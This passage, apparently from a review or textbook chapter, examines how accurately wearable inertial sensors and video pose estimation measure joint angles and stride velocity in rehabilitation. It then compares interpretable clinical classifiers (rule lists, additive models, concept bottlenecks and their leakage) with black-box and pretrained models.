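The software finds a segment's orientation by adding up the gyroscope's turning speeds over time, so any small constant error adds up too. A gyroscope that reads 0.05 degrees per second while lying still will be off by 3 degrees after a minute and 30 degrees after ten. This growing error is called drift.

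The accelerometer limits drift because it can detect which way is down from gravity whenever the sensor is nearly still. It can't measure heading, the compass direction in which a segment points, so some sensors add a magnetometer. Ceriola, Molinaro and colleagues (2026) warn in *IMU- and Vision-Based Measurement Techniques for Joint Kinematics* that nearby metal and medical equipment can cause errors of more than 30 degrees in the magnetometer's heading.

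A program has to continually adjust how much weight it gives each sensor's readings, and its settings matter more than the choice of program. Ceriola and colleagues describe a comparison of ten such programs in which orientation errors ranged from 3.8 to 7.1 degrees even with the best settings. The programs' developers had reported errors of about 1 degree.

The software also needs each sensor's orientation relative to the bone beneath it. If a forearm sensor is tilted by 5 degrees, the elbow angle can be wrong by 5 degrees throughout. Calibration is meant to remove this error. An operator can line the sensor up with the limb by eye or locate bony landmarks, or the patient can hold a known pose or make a known movement. In one test on elbows, lining up by eye gave an error of 6.3 degrees, a calibration movement 7.2 and a standing pose 8.2.

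Calibration is hardest in the patients who most need measuring. Many stroke survivors cannot fully straighten the affected arm. If calibration requires a straight arm but the patient's elbow stays bent by 20 degrees, the software records that angle as zero and hides the impairment. Sensors also shift with the skin and muscle under them, and no calibration can fully correct for this.

### Angles from video

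Pose estimation finds the joints in a picture. A neural network takes in an image and returns coordinates for a fixed list of body points. It learns from photographs on which people have marked the joints by hand. COCO, a widely used collection, has more than 200,000 images, with 17 points marked on each person. For each point, many networks produce a map that scores how likely each part of the image is to contain it, and the software takes the best-scoring position.

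With one camera, the simplest method is to compute the angle from the flat image, as in the example above. This works only if the limb moves in the plane of the image. Suppose the patient keeps the elbow at the same angle but rotates the upper arm by 40 degrees, so that the forearm swings towards the camera. In the image, the wrist moves from (20, 15) to about (15.3, 15), and the computed flexion wrongly rises from 126.9 to 134.4 degrees.

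Several cameras at known positions can locate the wrist in space. Each camera's image gives a line on which the wrist must lie, and the wrist is where the lines meet. Another method is to fit a model of the human body, with bones of fixed length and an elbow that bends like a hinge, to the image from a single camera.

In *Validation of markerless human pose estimation methods for clinical assessment*, Rode, Willi and colleagues (2026) compared these single-camera methods on 46 patients with shoulder or elbow problems. The patients bent and straightened both arms in front of an ordinary webcam. One program, RTMW, computed the joint angle from the flat image, and another, HSMR, fitted a body model. A surgeon with six years of experience estimated the same angles by eye. The reference measurements came from a laboratory system of 15 infrared cameras that tracked 32 reflective markers on the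 patient's skin.

| Average size of the difference from the laboratory | Flat image | Body model | Surgeon's eye |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elbow flexion | 10.9° | 5.0° | 5.4° |
| Elbow extension | 5.5° | 6.3° | 5.2° |

The flat-image program nearly always overestimated flexion, by up to about 13 degrees at the largest angles. Rode and colleagues attribute this to patients turning their forearms out of the image plane. The body model handled these cases better, but at the extremes of movement it sometimes placed the wrist at the outer edge of the reconstructed arm, which is anatomically impossible.

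### Errors by joint and plane

Researchers describe joint movement in three planes. The knee bends and straightens in the sagittal plane, seen from the side. It tips inwards or outwards in the frontal plane, seen from the front. The leg twists about its own length in the transverse plane.

*Video-Based Markerless Motion Capture for Clinical and Rehabilitation Biomechanics* (Delaplace, Piche and colleagues, 2026) reviews 117 studies that compared video systems with a reference, usually laboratory motion capture. The table gives the review's median errors beside those from an experiment by Ma and colleagues, which Ceriola and colleagues describe. Ma and colleagues filmed seven people walking with inertial sensors on, so both methods measured the same steps.

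| Joint and plane | Video, median (number of studies) | Inertial, seven people | Video, same seven people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hip, sagittal | 5.5° (57) | 5.2° | 6.2° |
| Hip, frontal | 4.3° (17) | 6.1° | 4.1° |
| Hip, transverse | 5.7° (12) | 6.1° | 4.8° |
| Knee, sagittal | 5.6° (65) | 5.7° | 7.4° |
| Knee, frontal | 4.8° (5) | – | – |
| Knee, transverse | 5.9° (3) | – | – |
| Ankle, sagittal | 5.9° (49) | 7.5° | 8.2° |
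| Ankle, frontal | 9.0° (4) | – | – |
| Ankle, transverse | 11.1° (1) | – | – |

The inertial sensors did better at the knee and the video at the hip in the frontal and transverse planes. The ankle is difficult to measure with either method, partly because the foot is short.

The figures outside the sagittal plane come from very few studies, mostly of walking, in which the leg twists very little. In another experiment that Ceriola and colleagues cite, 30 adults jumped, lunged and changed direction, and transverse errors reached 56.6 degrees with video and 116.8 degrees with inertial sensors. The lack of evidence matters for neurological patients because therapists are often looking for a leg that swings outwards or a hip that turns inwards.

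Arm joint angles can also be hard to measure. In *Concurrent Validation of a Multi-Camera Markerless Motion Capture System Against Inertial Sensors*, ten healthy people wearing inertial sensors reached for an object in front of eight cameras. The elbow angles from the two systems rose and fell together but typically differed by about 12 degrees. Since neither system was a laboratory reference, the experiment cannot show which was wrong.

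Most of these studies tested healthy people. Only about 19% of those in Delaplace and colleagues' review included patients with conditions such as stroke or Parkinson's disease, and the median study had 17 participants. However, *REEV SENSE IMUs for Gait Analysis in Stroke* found that inertial sensors had average errors below 5 degrees at the knee and ankle, including in stroke survivors, though they were less accurate for people who used walkers.

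The laboratory reference also has errors, because its markers move with the skin rather than the bone. For hip rotation, Ceriola and colleagues report that even a reference laboratory cannot reliably detect a change in one person smaller than 7.4 to 10.2 degrees. Laboratories also define joint axes differently, so two systems can give different angles for the same posture even when both locate the joints correctly. To allow for this, *Calibrated Uncertainty for Trustworthy Clinical Gait Analysis* (2026) subtracts the average difference between its video system and the markers before calculating errors. That is reasonable for comparing movement curves, but a clinic without a marker system cannot measure this difference.

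In a treadmill study that Ceriola and colleagues cite, subtracting the constant part of an inertial system's knee-angle error reduced the error from 7.9 to 3.8 degrees.

### Are the errors small enough?

Gait researchers often use a scale from McGinley and colleagues, on which an error of up to 2 degrees is acceptable, 2 to 5 degrees is reasonable but needs care, and more than 5 degrees is likely to mislead. Of the sagittal leg measurements in Delaplace and colleagues' review, about 6% had errors of up to 2 degrees and 57% had errors of more than 5 degrees.

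A fixed scale is only a rough guide, because a system needs to detect the changes that clinicians care about. In *Estimating Minimal Clinically Important Differences for Knee Range of Motion after Stroke*, Guzik, Drużbicki and colleagues (2020) tried to find the smallest meaningful change in how far the knee bends and straightens during walking. They measured 50 stroke survivors before and after four weeks of rehabilitation and asked the patients whether they had noticed a difference. The 34 who reported an improvement had gained an average of 8.48 degrees on the affected side.

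The researchers adopted this figure, but their three other methods gave 7.71, 3.9 and 1.86 degrees. The 1.86-degree value reflects only how much readings varied among patients who noticed no change. The 7.71-degree value is an average over everyone who improved, including those who improved a lot, so the smallest change that patients notice is probably lower.

A median error of 5.6 degrees at the knee may look small enough to detect a change of 8.48 degrees. Whether it is depends on what kind of error it is. A constant error cancels out when a therapist subtracts one visit's measurement from the next. Random errors do not cancel, because each visit adds a new one. The smallest change that exceeds random error with 95% confidence is

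minimal detectable change = 1.96 × √2 × standard error of measurement,

where √2 appears because a change involves two measurements. If the whole 5.6 degrees were random, the system could detect only changes above 15.5 degrees. If it were all constant, the system could detect very small ones. Validation studies that report a single error figure leave this open.

In Rode and colleagues' study, repeated flexion measurements with the body model had a standard error of 2.43 degrees. The minimal detectable change was therefore 6.7 degrees, below the 10 degrees that they considered clinically important. The flat-image program's minimal detectable change was also below 10 degrees, even though it overestimated flexion by almost 11 degrees on average, because it made much the same error each time. A therapist could use it to follow one patient, but should not compare its reading with a surgeon's estimate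 from last month. Even for one patient, readings from different visits may not be comparable, because the overestimate depends on how the forearm is turned and the patient may hold the arm differently. The repeated measurements all came from a single session, so they did not test repeatability between visits.

For elbow extension, the important difference was 5 degrees, and no method could detect it reliably. The surgeon came closest, with 5.6 degrees.

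In a jump-landing test, Chougule, Dowsett and colleagues (2026, *Accuracy and Validity of 3D Markerless Motion Capture Compared to Marker-Based Systems*) found the same contrast between absolute values and changes. For the inward tilt of the knee, 95% of the differences between a video program's measurements and the laboratory's lay between −12.9 and 25.7 degrees. For the change in tilt after the foot touched the ground, the differences stayed within about 3.5 degrees either way.

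Walking speed is easier to measure accurately than joint angles. *Real-Time Gait Analysis of the Pelvis and Lower Limbs* used seven inertial sensors on ten healthy adults and found a typical speed error of 0.03 m/s, less than a third of the change that counts as substantial in older people.

Sensors and cameras are also alternatives to clinicians' own measurements, which are far from perfect. Rode and colleagues cite a test on cadavers in which raters' estimates by eye differed from motion capture by an average of 8.4 degrees for elbow flexion and 12.2 degrees for extension. Goniometers did only slightly better. A video system with an error of 5 degrees may therefore improve on the measurements made in many clinics, even if it falls short of the laboratory standard.

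### What remains opaque

A classifier that receives joint angles from video still depends on a neural network to estimate the pose. Nobody can follow how that network turns pixels into the coordinates of a wrist. In some products, even the type of network is secret. Delaplace and colleagues excluded eleven studies for this reason, including studies of Theia3D, one of the systems clinics use most.

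A black box that estimates joint positions is easier to accept than one that outputs a diagnosis. Software can draw the estimated joints over the video, and anyone can see, without medical training, whether the dot for the wrist is on the wrist. Developers can also test the estimates against markers without asking experts to agree on a label. If a classifier built on the joint angles gives a surprising result, the therapist can first check the video for misplaced joints.

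A joint angle can be precise and still be wrong. A pose estimator may return coordinates for a wrist hidden behind the body, and the software will then compute an angle from them to a tenth of a degree. A body model rules out impossible joint angles, so its mistakes tend to look like ordinary movement. An error in depth may not be visible when the estimated pose is drawn over the image. At 30 frames a second, a one-minute exercise also produces 1,800 frames, far more than a therapist will check.

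Mistakes may also be more common when a patient's body or movement is unusual. *A comparison of lower extremity squat, lunge, and hip hinge kinematics* notes that people label the training images by hand, which involves judgement, and that a network can perform poorly on anything missing from those images. The images may not include patients with a contracted arm or a walking frame.

Reporting uncertainty with each angle is a partial remedy. The system in *Calibrated Uncertainty for Trustworthy Clinical Gait Analysis* produces a standard deviation for every joint in every frame. A therapist who reads "127 degrees, give or take 12" knows to check the video. This helps only if the stated uncertainty matches the real errors, which researchers need to test on patients too.

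Inertial systems can be opaque as well. The traditional calculation follows steps that an engineer can inspect, but newer systems use a neural network to estimate the angles directly from the signals. Ceriola and colleagues describe systems that estimate the angles of the whole leg from a single sensor on the pelvis. With no sensor on the shin or thigh, such a system infers the knee angle from how the people in its training data walked. For a patient with a stiff knee, the output may reflect how those people's knees moved instead of the patient's, even though it has a familiar name and unit.

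Joint angles therefore satisfy premise 3 only when the therapist can check them against a video or the patient in the room. Otherwise, the therapist can still follow the steps from the angle to the judgement, but has to rely on validation for the angle itself, as with any other black box.

### Stride velocity and the European Medicines Agency

One measurement from a wearable sensor has passed an official test of this kind. Duchenne muscular dystrophy is a childhood disease in which the muscles weaken until the patient can no longer walk. Drug trials have usually measured its progress with the six-minute walk test, in which a child walks as far as possible up and down a corridor. The result depends on the child's mood, tiredness and health that day.

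The alternative is the 95th centile of stride velocity (SV95C), the speed that only the fastest 5% of a child's strides exceed. The child wears an ankle sensor during everyday life, and software detects each stride and calculates its length and speed from the acceleration and rotation of the lower leg. SV95C thus estimates how fast the child can move, without anyone having to ask for a special effort.

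The European Medicines Agency accepted stride velocity 95th centile in two stages. Its *Qualification opinion on stride velocity 95th centile as a secondary endpoint* (2019) allowed trials to use it as a supporting measure. Its *Qualification Opinion for Stride velocity 95th centile as primary endpoint* (2023) allowed it as the main measure of whether a drug works, for children aged four and over who can still walk. According to *Evidentiary basis of the first regulatory qualification*, it was the first digital measure accepted for this purpose.

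The evidence covered several separate questions:

- **Accuracy.** In 31 walk tests by 23 patients, the sensor's distance differed from the physiotherapist's by an average of 0.75 metres over about 308 metres, after a correction for turns. In a motion-capture laboratory, the system detected 98.7% of the strides of eight healthy people.
- **Reliability.** In 52 patients, measurements a month apart agreed almost perfectly, with a coefficient of 0.97 out of 1. Weekdays and weekends differed by about 7%, so recordings need to cover both.
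- **Difference from healthy children.** The median was 1.56 m/s in 125 patients and 2.71 m/s in 66 healthy children.
- **Agreement with existing tests.** In 107 patients, the correlation with the six-minute walk distance was 0.66.
- **Sensitivity to change.** The median fell by 0.04 m/s in three months and by 0.20 m/s in a year. It rose in 11 patients who started taking corticosteroids, the standard treatment.

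All of this required the output to be a quantity that physiotherapists and laboratories could measure in other ways, but doctors did not have to follow the software's calculations. For the same reason, the agency's acceptance covers any wearable device whose accuracy and reliability are established. A score that existed only as the output of one company's network could hardly get approval on those terms.

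The agency's committee had doubts about what the measure means to patients. In surveys, patients, carers and professionals considered stairs, falls and the ability to get up or change seats without help more important than stride speed. The manufacturer proposed that a change of 0.10 to 0.20 m/s was meaningful, but it had compared changes with doctors' ratings for only 12 children and with parents' ratings for only 15. The committee did not consider the threshold justified. It was also concerned that changes in SV95C poorly matched changes in the older tests. It accepted the measure mainly as a substitute for the six-minute walk, and only if a trial's other results are consistent with it.

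A later trial supports the manufacturer's explanation that the older tests react more slowly. *Stride Velocity 95th Centile Detects Decline in Ambulatory Function Over Shorter Intervals* reports on 47 participants aged 6 to 11 in a trial of a drug that did not help. SV95C showed moderate sensitivity to their decline by week 12, while the six-minute walk did not do so until week 36. *Real-world walking speed as a digital biomarker and outcome measure* found 14 ongoing studies connected with the measure.

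SV95C is accepted for drug trials but is less useful for the care of one child. A trial averages over many patients, so random errors largely cancel. In a single patient, the standard error of 0.07 m/s gives a minimal detectable change of 0.19 m/s, about as much as the typical patient loses in a year.

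## Classifiers that can be followed step by step, and their accuracy

A therapist can check joint angles against a video. If a deep neural network then turns those angles into a label, the therapist can check the label too, but not how the network reached it. Horst and colleagues gave their networks joint angles and floor forces, and still needed relevance maps to find out which parts of a stride identified a person. *Explainable artificial intelligence for gait analysis*, a systematic review, lists other networks that researchers needed such maps to interpret, even though the inputs were forces that gait laboratories routinely measure.

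A model is interpretable if its users can follow its computation. According to Rudin, no single definition of interpretability suits every field, but developers usually achieve it by restricting the model's form. They often limit the number of features, because people can keep only about seven things in mind at once.

### Rules and small trees

The simplest restricted form is a list of if-then rules. For the movement of lifting a cup to the mouth, an invented list might be:

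1. If the trunk moves forward by more than 10 centimetres, the label is "compensation".
2. Otherwise, if the shoulder rises by more than 3 centimetres and the elbow stays bent by more than 40 degrees, the label is "compensation".
3. Otherwise, the label is "no compensation".

If a patient's trunk moves 12 centimetres, rule 1 determines the classification without using the other measurements. A therapist who disagrees can dispute the measurement, the threshold or the rule itself.

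A decision tree arranges such questions in branches, so that the answer to one determines which comes next. A tree with at most *d* questions on any path has up to 2^*d* endings. Three questions give up to 8 endings, which fit on a page, and ten give up to 1,024. A therapist could still follow one patient's path through the larger tree, but could not check the whole tree for unreasonable branches.

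Rudin describes a program called CORELS that finds rules like these by searching a dataset for the best short list. For predicting whether defendants will reoffend, it found three rules based on age and past crimes that are as accurate as the proprietary COMPAS program. COMPAS needs more than 130 entries per person. If 1% of entries contain a typing error, about 73% of the forms (1 − 0.99^130) contain at least one.

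A weakness of rules is that a small measurement error can change the label when a patient is near a threshold. If the threshold is 10 centimetres, a patient whose trunk moves 9.9 centimetres gets a different label from one whose trunk moves 10.1, even though a video system can easily be wrong by more than that difference.

### Additive models

An additive model avoids these jumps by giving each feature a smooth curve and adding up the results:

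score = *b* + *f*₁(*x*₁) + *f*₂(*x*₂) + … + *f*ₙ(*x*ₙ)

Here *b* is a starting value, *x*₁ is the first feature and *f*₁ is its curve. The model turns the score into a probability by computing 1 / (1 + e^(−score)), which is 0.5 for a score of 0 and approaches 1 as the score rises.

Suppose a clinic uses such a model to estimate the risk that an older patient will fall within a year. The curves and numbers are invented:

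| Feature | Patient's value | Contribution to score |
|---|---|---|
| Starting value | – | −2.0 |
| Walking speed | 0.8 m/s | +0.9 |
| Variation in stride time | 4% | +0.6 |
| Time with both feet on the ground | 30% of the stride | +0.3 |
| **Total** | | **−0.2** |

The probability is 1 / (1 + e^0.2) = 0.45. Suppose the therapist remembers that the patient slowed down to talk, and a second walk gives a speed of 1.0 m/s. The speed curve has a value of +0.3 at that speed, so the score falls to −0.8 and the probability to 0.31. The therapist can do these calculations with a printed chart and a calculator.

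These contributions resemble Shapley values, but they are always faithful to the model because they are its actual computation. In logistic regression, the oldest model of this kind, every curve is a straight line. Aghababa and Andrysek (2024), in *Exploration and demonstration of explainable machine learning models*, included logistic regression among four models that distinguished two types of artificial knee. The models used 19 gait measurements from videos of 21 people with above-knee amputations.

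A model that only adds up a separate term for each feature cannot represent interactions between features. If slow walking is dangerous only in patients whose strides are also irregular, the model needs an extra term that depends on both features, which a clinic can display as a coloured map. A few such terms are manageable, but covering every pair of 19 features would take 171 of them.

Some features are also closely related. Slow walkers usually take short steps, so a model can predict about equally well whether it assigns the risk to speed, step length or both. The curves therefore show how the model calculates risk, but they may be a poor guide to what makes patients fall.

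A sum is also of little use if nobody knows what its terms stand for. *Self-Explaining Neural Networks for Transparent Parkinson's Disease Screening* presents a network whose output is a sum of 16 contributions. The largest averages about +2.0 for people with Parkinson's disease and −1.0 for healthy people, and nine of the 16 have little effect. The sum resembles the table above, but its terms are named only C1 to C16. A neurologist can see that C1 determined the result but cannot check C1 by examining the patient.

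### Concept bottlenecks

A concept bottleneck has names for its terms from the start. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, describe it as two functions, one inside the other:

*ŷ* = *f*(*g*(*x*))

A neural network *g* turns the recording *x* into scores for named concepts, such as "trunk leans forward". A second model *f* computes the label *ŷ* from those scores alone. Some concepts, such as a bone spur on an X-ray, can't be written as a formula the way an elbow angle can, so *g* has to be trained on examples that experts have marked for every concept as well as for the final label. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* describes this extra labelling as a substantial burden.

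The benefit is that a clinician can correct a concept. In another invented example, *f* computes a score of −2 + 3 × (trunk leans forward) + 2 × (shoulder rises). For one cup movement, the network gives the two concepts 0.9 and 0.2:

- The score is −2 + 2.7 + 0.4 = 1.1, so the probability of compensation is 0.75.
- The therapist sees in the video that the trunk stayed upright and that the camera had followed a loose shirt. The therapist changes the first concept to 0.
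- The score becomes −2 + 0 + 0.4 = −1.6, and the probability falls to 0.17.

Koh and colleagues tested such corrections on 36,369 knee X-rays. Their models predicted ten concepts, including bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space, and used them to grade arthritis from 0 to 3. The typical error was 0.42 for the best bottlenecks and 0.44 for an ordinary network, so the bottleneck did not reduce accuracy. When they replaced two of the ten predicted concepts with a radiologist's recorded values, the error fell to about 0.3. No radiologist took part in the test, so it measured the benefit of accurate corrections but not how often a busy clinician would notice that a concept was wrong.

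Even here, part *f* was a small three-layer neural network. A radiologist could change a concept and see how the grade changed, but could not follow the arithmetic as in the example above. The researchers also tried a simple weighted sum. It was about as accurate before any corrections, but corrections improved it less, and the researchers could not explain why.

On photographs of 200 bird species, the bottleneck did reduce accuracy. The ordinary network was wrong 17.5% of the time, the best bottleneck 19.9% and the strictest one 24.0%. The strictest bottleneck trains *f* only on the experts' concept labels, whereas the best one trains both parts together and lets the concepts shift a little if that improves the final label. A setting, λ, determines how closely training keeps the concepts to the experts' labels. When the researchers set λ very low on the knee X-rays, correcting concepts made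 the grades slightly worse, because the concept scores no longer matched their names.

### Named concepts in ECG and movement data

Cardiology suits this design because many diagnoses already have written criteria. De Souza, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Clinically Interpretable Zero-Shot ECG Classification via Multimodal Learning and Expert-Aligned Descriptors*, trained a network to match ECGs with written descriptions, using a collection of 345,779 recordings. The system reports a diagnosis for a new ECG if the recording is similar enough to a sentence based on clinical guidelines. The sentence for right bundle branch block, a conduction fault, includes a QRS complex longer than 120 milliseconds.

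On 827 test ECGs from the same source, the readable system's average AUROC over six diagnoses was 0.861, against 0.871 for a network trained directly on the diagnoses. The two differed much more on some individual diagnoses. For right bundle branch block, the readable system scored 0.843 and the network 0.982, while for atrial fibrillation the readable system scored 0.862 and the network 0.708. There was no external test.

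The readable system also computes how similar the whole ECG is to the whole sentence, without measuring the QRS complex to check the 120-millisecond figure. The sentence includes the words "characteristic RBBB morphology", which name the diagnosis it is meant to justify. A cardiologist can check the claim by measuring the QRS complex, but the system may have reached it another way.

The network in *TRACE* (Jia, Ma and colleagues, 2026) condenses an ECG into 32 numbers, divided into groups named perfusion (16 numbers), structure (8) and conduction (8). The part that diagnoses conduction disorders receives only the conduction group. On one large dataset, removing the grouping and a penalty that keeps the groups distinct lowered the AUROC by 0.017. But when the researchers assigned diagnoses to groups arbitrarily, the AUROC changed by no more than 0.0034 and the F1-score did not clearly change.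 They conclude that the medical grouping makes the model easier to audit without lowering the F1-score. However, since arbitrary assignments worked about as well, good accuracy is not evidence that the names are right. The network computes all three groups from one shared summary of the patient, so the conduction group could contain information about anything in the ECG.

*I-GraphECG* constrains its quantities more tightly. Its bottleneck consists of electrical properties of the heart, such as conduction delays, with units and permitted ranges. A fixed physical model must be able to rebuild the ECG from these values, so each is less likely to represent something other than the property it is named after.

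Other researchers look for concepts in a network after training it. *FoGConcept* (2026) splits the internal activity of a network that detects freezing of gait into many features and matches some of them to movements such as shuffling, turning or trembling in place. *CADENCE* (2026) does something similar with a large ECG model and finds that related conduction disorders group together in a second dataset too. These are post-hoc explanations, and the names given to the features are the researchers' interpretations.

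A standard bottleneck reports whether a concept is present but not when, which is a problem for movement but not for X-rays. *X-CHAR*, a paper on a system for recognising complex activities, describes this as the main limitation of existing bottlenecks, because the order of events can be essential. For example, leaning forward would get the same concept score whether it happened before reaching for a cup or while drinking.

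### When a concept carries more than its name

Leakage occurs when concept scores contain information that their names do not state. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, demonstrate it with a label that is positive if either of two concepts is present. Applied to the cup movement, a patient compensates if the trunk leans or the shoulder rises. Suppose the network produces these scores for "trunk leans forward":

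| What the patient does | True value | Network's score |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0.05 |
| Raises the shoulder only | 0 | 0.35 |
| Leans forward | 1 | 0.95 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the model is right every time about whether the trunk leaned. But *f* can use the difference between 0.05 and 0.35 to tell whether the shoulder rose. If the therapist then changes 0.35 to 0 because the trunk did not lean, *f* loses this evidence about the shoulder and may predict the wrong label, even though the correction was accurate.

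In the notation of information theory, a concept leaks information about the label *Y* if *I*(*Ĉ*; *Y*) > *I*(*C*; *Y*), meaning that the network's score for the concept, *Ĉ*, reveals more about the label than the true concept, *C*, does. Parisini and colleagues also define leakage between concepts, which is what happens in the table. In their medical example, a model recommends cancer treatment from biopsy concepts such as tumour grade. Treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, but none of the concepts covers this, so the model's score for grade may also encode signs of spread. When an oncologist corrects the grade, the recommendation then changes for reasons unrelated to grade.

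Training the two parts separately and passing on only 0 or 1 prevents this, but it discards the network's uncertainty and cannot supply a missing concept.

*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) points out that even accurate concepts can leak, so ordinary testing does not expose leakage. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) checks more directly by shuffling the concept labels among the training images, so that "black wings" may belong to a white bird, and training the model again. The concepts then contain nothing useful, so a model that still predicts the species must be getting its information another way. One existing design, LF-CBM, leaked strongly in this test.

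A low leakage score does not show that a model relies on its concepts either. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) compares four designs, and the one with almost no leakage, ECBM, scores low because it predicts the label from the image rather than from its concepts, so no extra information needs to pass through them.

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that some leakage is desirable because lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete. With only 22 named concepts for the bird photographs, a strict bottleneck identified 47.6% of the birds correctly, while a version with 500 additional unnamed numbers identified 73.3%. The second model still responded properly to corrections because its training penalised wrong labels when all the named concepts were set to their true values. On average, about four of the five most heavily weighted inputs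 for each species were the same as in the strict model.

This is a good argument against a model that is wrong half the time, but it is less reassuring to a clinician with one patient, whose result may have depended mainly on the 500 unnamed numbers. Espinosa Zarlenga also accepts that leakage can allow a model to use shortcuts, though he considers that a problem of neural networks in general. A reasonable compromise would be to display how much of the score came from the named concepts. If most of it came from the unnamed numbers instead, the clinician would know to treat the model as a black box for that patient.

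### The argument that readability costs nothing

Rudin reports that on data with meaningful features, logistic regression and short rule lists often perform about as well as neural networks or large collections of decision trees. At least for such data, she calls it a myth that a model people can follow must be less accurate, as many developers assume. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1%. Being able to read the models helped more than the choice of algorithm, because it led her team to errors in the data and false assumptions about how the data arose.

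She and others have since developed a theory of why this happens. For a given dataset, many different models usually have an error within a small margin of the lowest achievable. They call these models the Rashomon set, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) shows that, under certain assumptions, a large Rashomon set contains a simpler model. One assumption is that simple models can approximate complicated ones, as a curve with a few bends can approximate one with many.

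*A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023) gives another reason to expect large sets of nearly equally accurate models. When outcomes are partly random, a complicated model tends to fit the randomness, so analysts choose from a simpler family, in which a larger share of the models are nearly as good as the best. Medical labels are often noisy, as the poor agreement between EEG readers shows. But noisy labels also shrink the measured gap between a good model and a better one, so when two models score equally well, the noise may be part of the reason.

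The theory's proponents acknowledge its limits. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) considers it well established for tabular data that interpretability does not require giving up accuracy, and *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) notes that the effect may be weaker where there is little noise. For images, *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) reports that some networks with a readable structure, including ones that compare a new case with stored examples, matched the accuracy of unrestricted networks.

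A wrist recording is not a table of meaningful features until someone computes them, and Rudin's main argument starts after that step.

### What hand-made features throw away

Computing features from a recording can remove information about the label but can't add any, so *I*(*F*(*x*); *Y*) ≤ *I*(*x*; *Y*), where *F*(*x*) is the features of recording *x*, *Y* is the label and *I* is mutual information. For example, Lee and colleagues' summary figures for a stroke exercise, such as the maximum and average elbow angle, would be the same if the movement ran backwards. A patient who reaches smoothly and then trembles near the mouth could therefore get the same summary as one who trembles at the start.

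However, information is useful only if the model can find it, and a network that starts from raw numbers needs many examples to do so. Koh and colleagues worked out how much named concepts can help in a simple case where everything is linear and the label depends on the recording only through the concepts. With a great deal of training data, the extra error from having limited data compares as follows:

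(extra error with concepts) / (extra error without) ≤ ((*k*/*d*) × *σ*²_Y + *σ*²_C) / (*σ*²_Y + *σ*²_C)

Here *k* is the number of concepts, *d* is the number of raw inputs, and *σ*²_Y and *σ*²_C are the amounts of noise in the label and in the concepts. Suppose there are 10 concepts and 1,000 inputs, and the label noise is 1. If the concept noise is 0.1, the ratio is at most 0.11 / 1.1 = 0.10, so the concepts remove at least nine-tenths of the extra error. If the concept noise is 2, the ratio is at most 2.01 / 3 = 0.67, so the guaranteed reduction is only about a third. Accurately measured concepts therefore help a lot when there are few patients. The knee X-rays fit this pattern, since one of the bottlenecks needed only about a quarter of the data to match the ordinary network. But if the concepts omit something relevant, the raw-signal network will eventually become more accurate than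 the bottleneck as the data grow.

### Comparisons on sensor data

Studies of walking gave mixed evidence before large wearable datasets became available. In *Explaining Deep Learning Models for Age-related Gait Classification*, Zheng, Reneman and colleagues (2023) trained networks to distinguish people over 65 from younger adults using lower-back acceleration. They split 244 people into groups of 146 for training, 49 for tuning and 49 for testing, and did no external test. A network given one stride at a time classified 81.4% of strides correctly, and one given eight strides together classified 84.5% of the eight-stride segments correctly.

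The researchers did not train a feature-based model on the same people. They cite an earlier study that reached 90% with hand-made gait measures. They also cite a study of people with multiple sclerosis, in which a network detected those who fall with an AUROC of 0.88, compared with 0.79 for a conventional method. The 90% comes from different people, and with 49 people in the test, a gap of five or six points could easily be due to chance. The researchers had also rescaled every signal and stretched every stride to the same length. They acknowledge that this may have removed information about walking speed, which a feature-based model would almost certainly use.

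In a 2019 contest to estimate age and sex from walking, the organisers supplied motion-sensor recordings of 745 people. *Using Wearable Sensors for Sex Classification and Age Estimation from Walking Patterns* reports that the best deep model had an average error of 5.39 years for age and misclassified sex 24.23% of the time. Deep networks did better overall than methods based on hand-made features.

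Newer studies use pretrained models. Developers first train a network on many unlabelled recordings, for instance by having it fill in hidden stretches of the signal. They then need far fewer labelled patients to adapt it to a particular task. *OpenMHC* (Schuetz, Bai and colleagues, 2026) compared such models with hand-made features on data from 11,894 users of iPhones and Apple Watches. It split the participants into separate groups for training (60%), tuning (10%) and testing (30%), but all came from the same phone study.

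The best pretrained model was a version of Google's LSM-2, which received minute-by-minute data such as steps and heart rate. The main alternative was XGBoost, a large collection of decision trees, which received 495 features of activity, sleep and daily rhythm. The table gives the percentage reduction in error relative to a simple linear model. A negative number means the model did worse than the linear one.

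| What the models predicted | XGBoost, 495 features | LSM-2, pretrained |
|---|---|---|
| All 32 outcomes | 12.3 | 16.5 |
| Demographics | 47.1 | 41.1 |
| Medical conditions and risk | −1.8 | −1.3 |
| Vital signs and blood tests | 16.8 | 27.0 |
| Mental well-being | −6.7 | 1.6 |
| Sleep and lifestyle | 6.2 | 14.0 |

The pretrained model performed best overall, mostly because of its results on vital signs, blood tests, sleep and lifestyle. For medical conditions, which matter most to a doctor, neither model outperformed the linear one. The linear model had an advantage because only it received age, sex and body mass index. But clinicians have this information too, and they can follow a linear model's calculations.

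XGBoost takes named quantities as input, but like Aggul's random forest, it has too many trees to follow step by step. Good results for hand-made features therefore often come from a classifier that is also a black box. These results show that the features contain the necessary information, but not whether a short rule list or a sum of a few curves could extract it.

*Learning Human Health and Diseases from 24-hour Wrist Movement* (2026) compares a pretrained movement model with 18 behavioural traits measured by the device. Both received the same clinical information about each person. In recognising 102 existing diseases, the pretrained model was better for 47, worse for 2 and not clearly different for 53. Its average AUROC was 0.028 higher, which means it correctly ordered about 28 more of every 1,000 pairs of people, one with the disease and one without. Adding the pretrained model to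 the clinical information raised AUROC by 0.044 on average, so the 18 traits must have added about 0.016, a little over a third as much.

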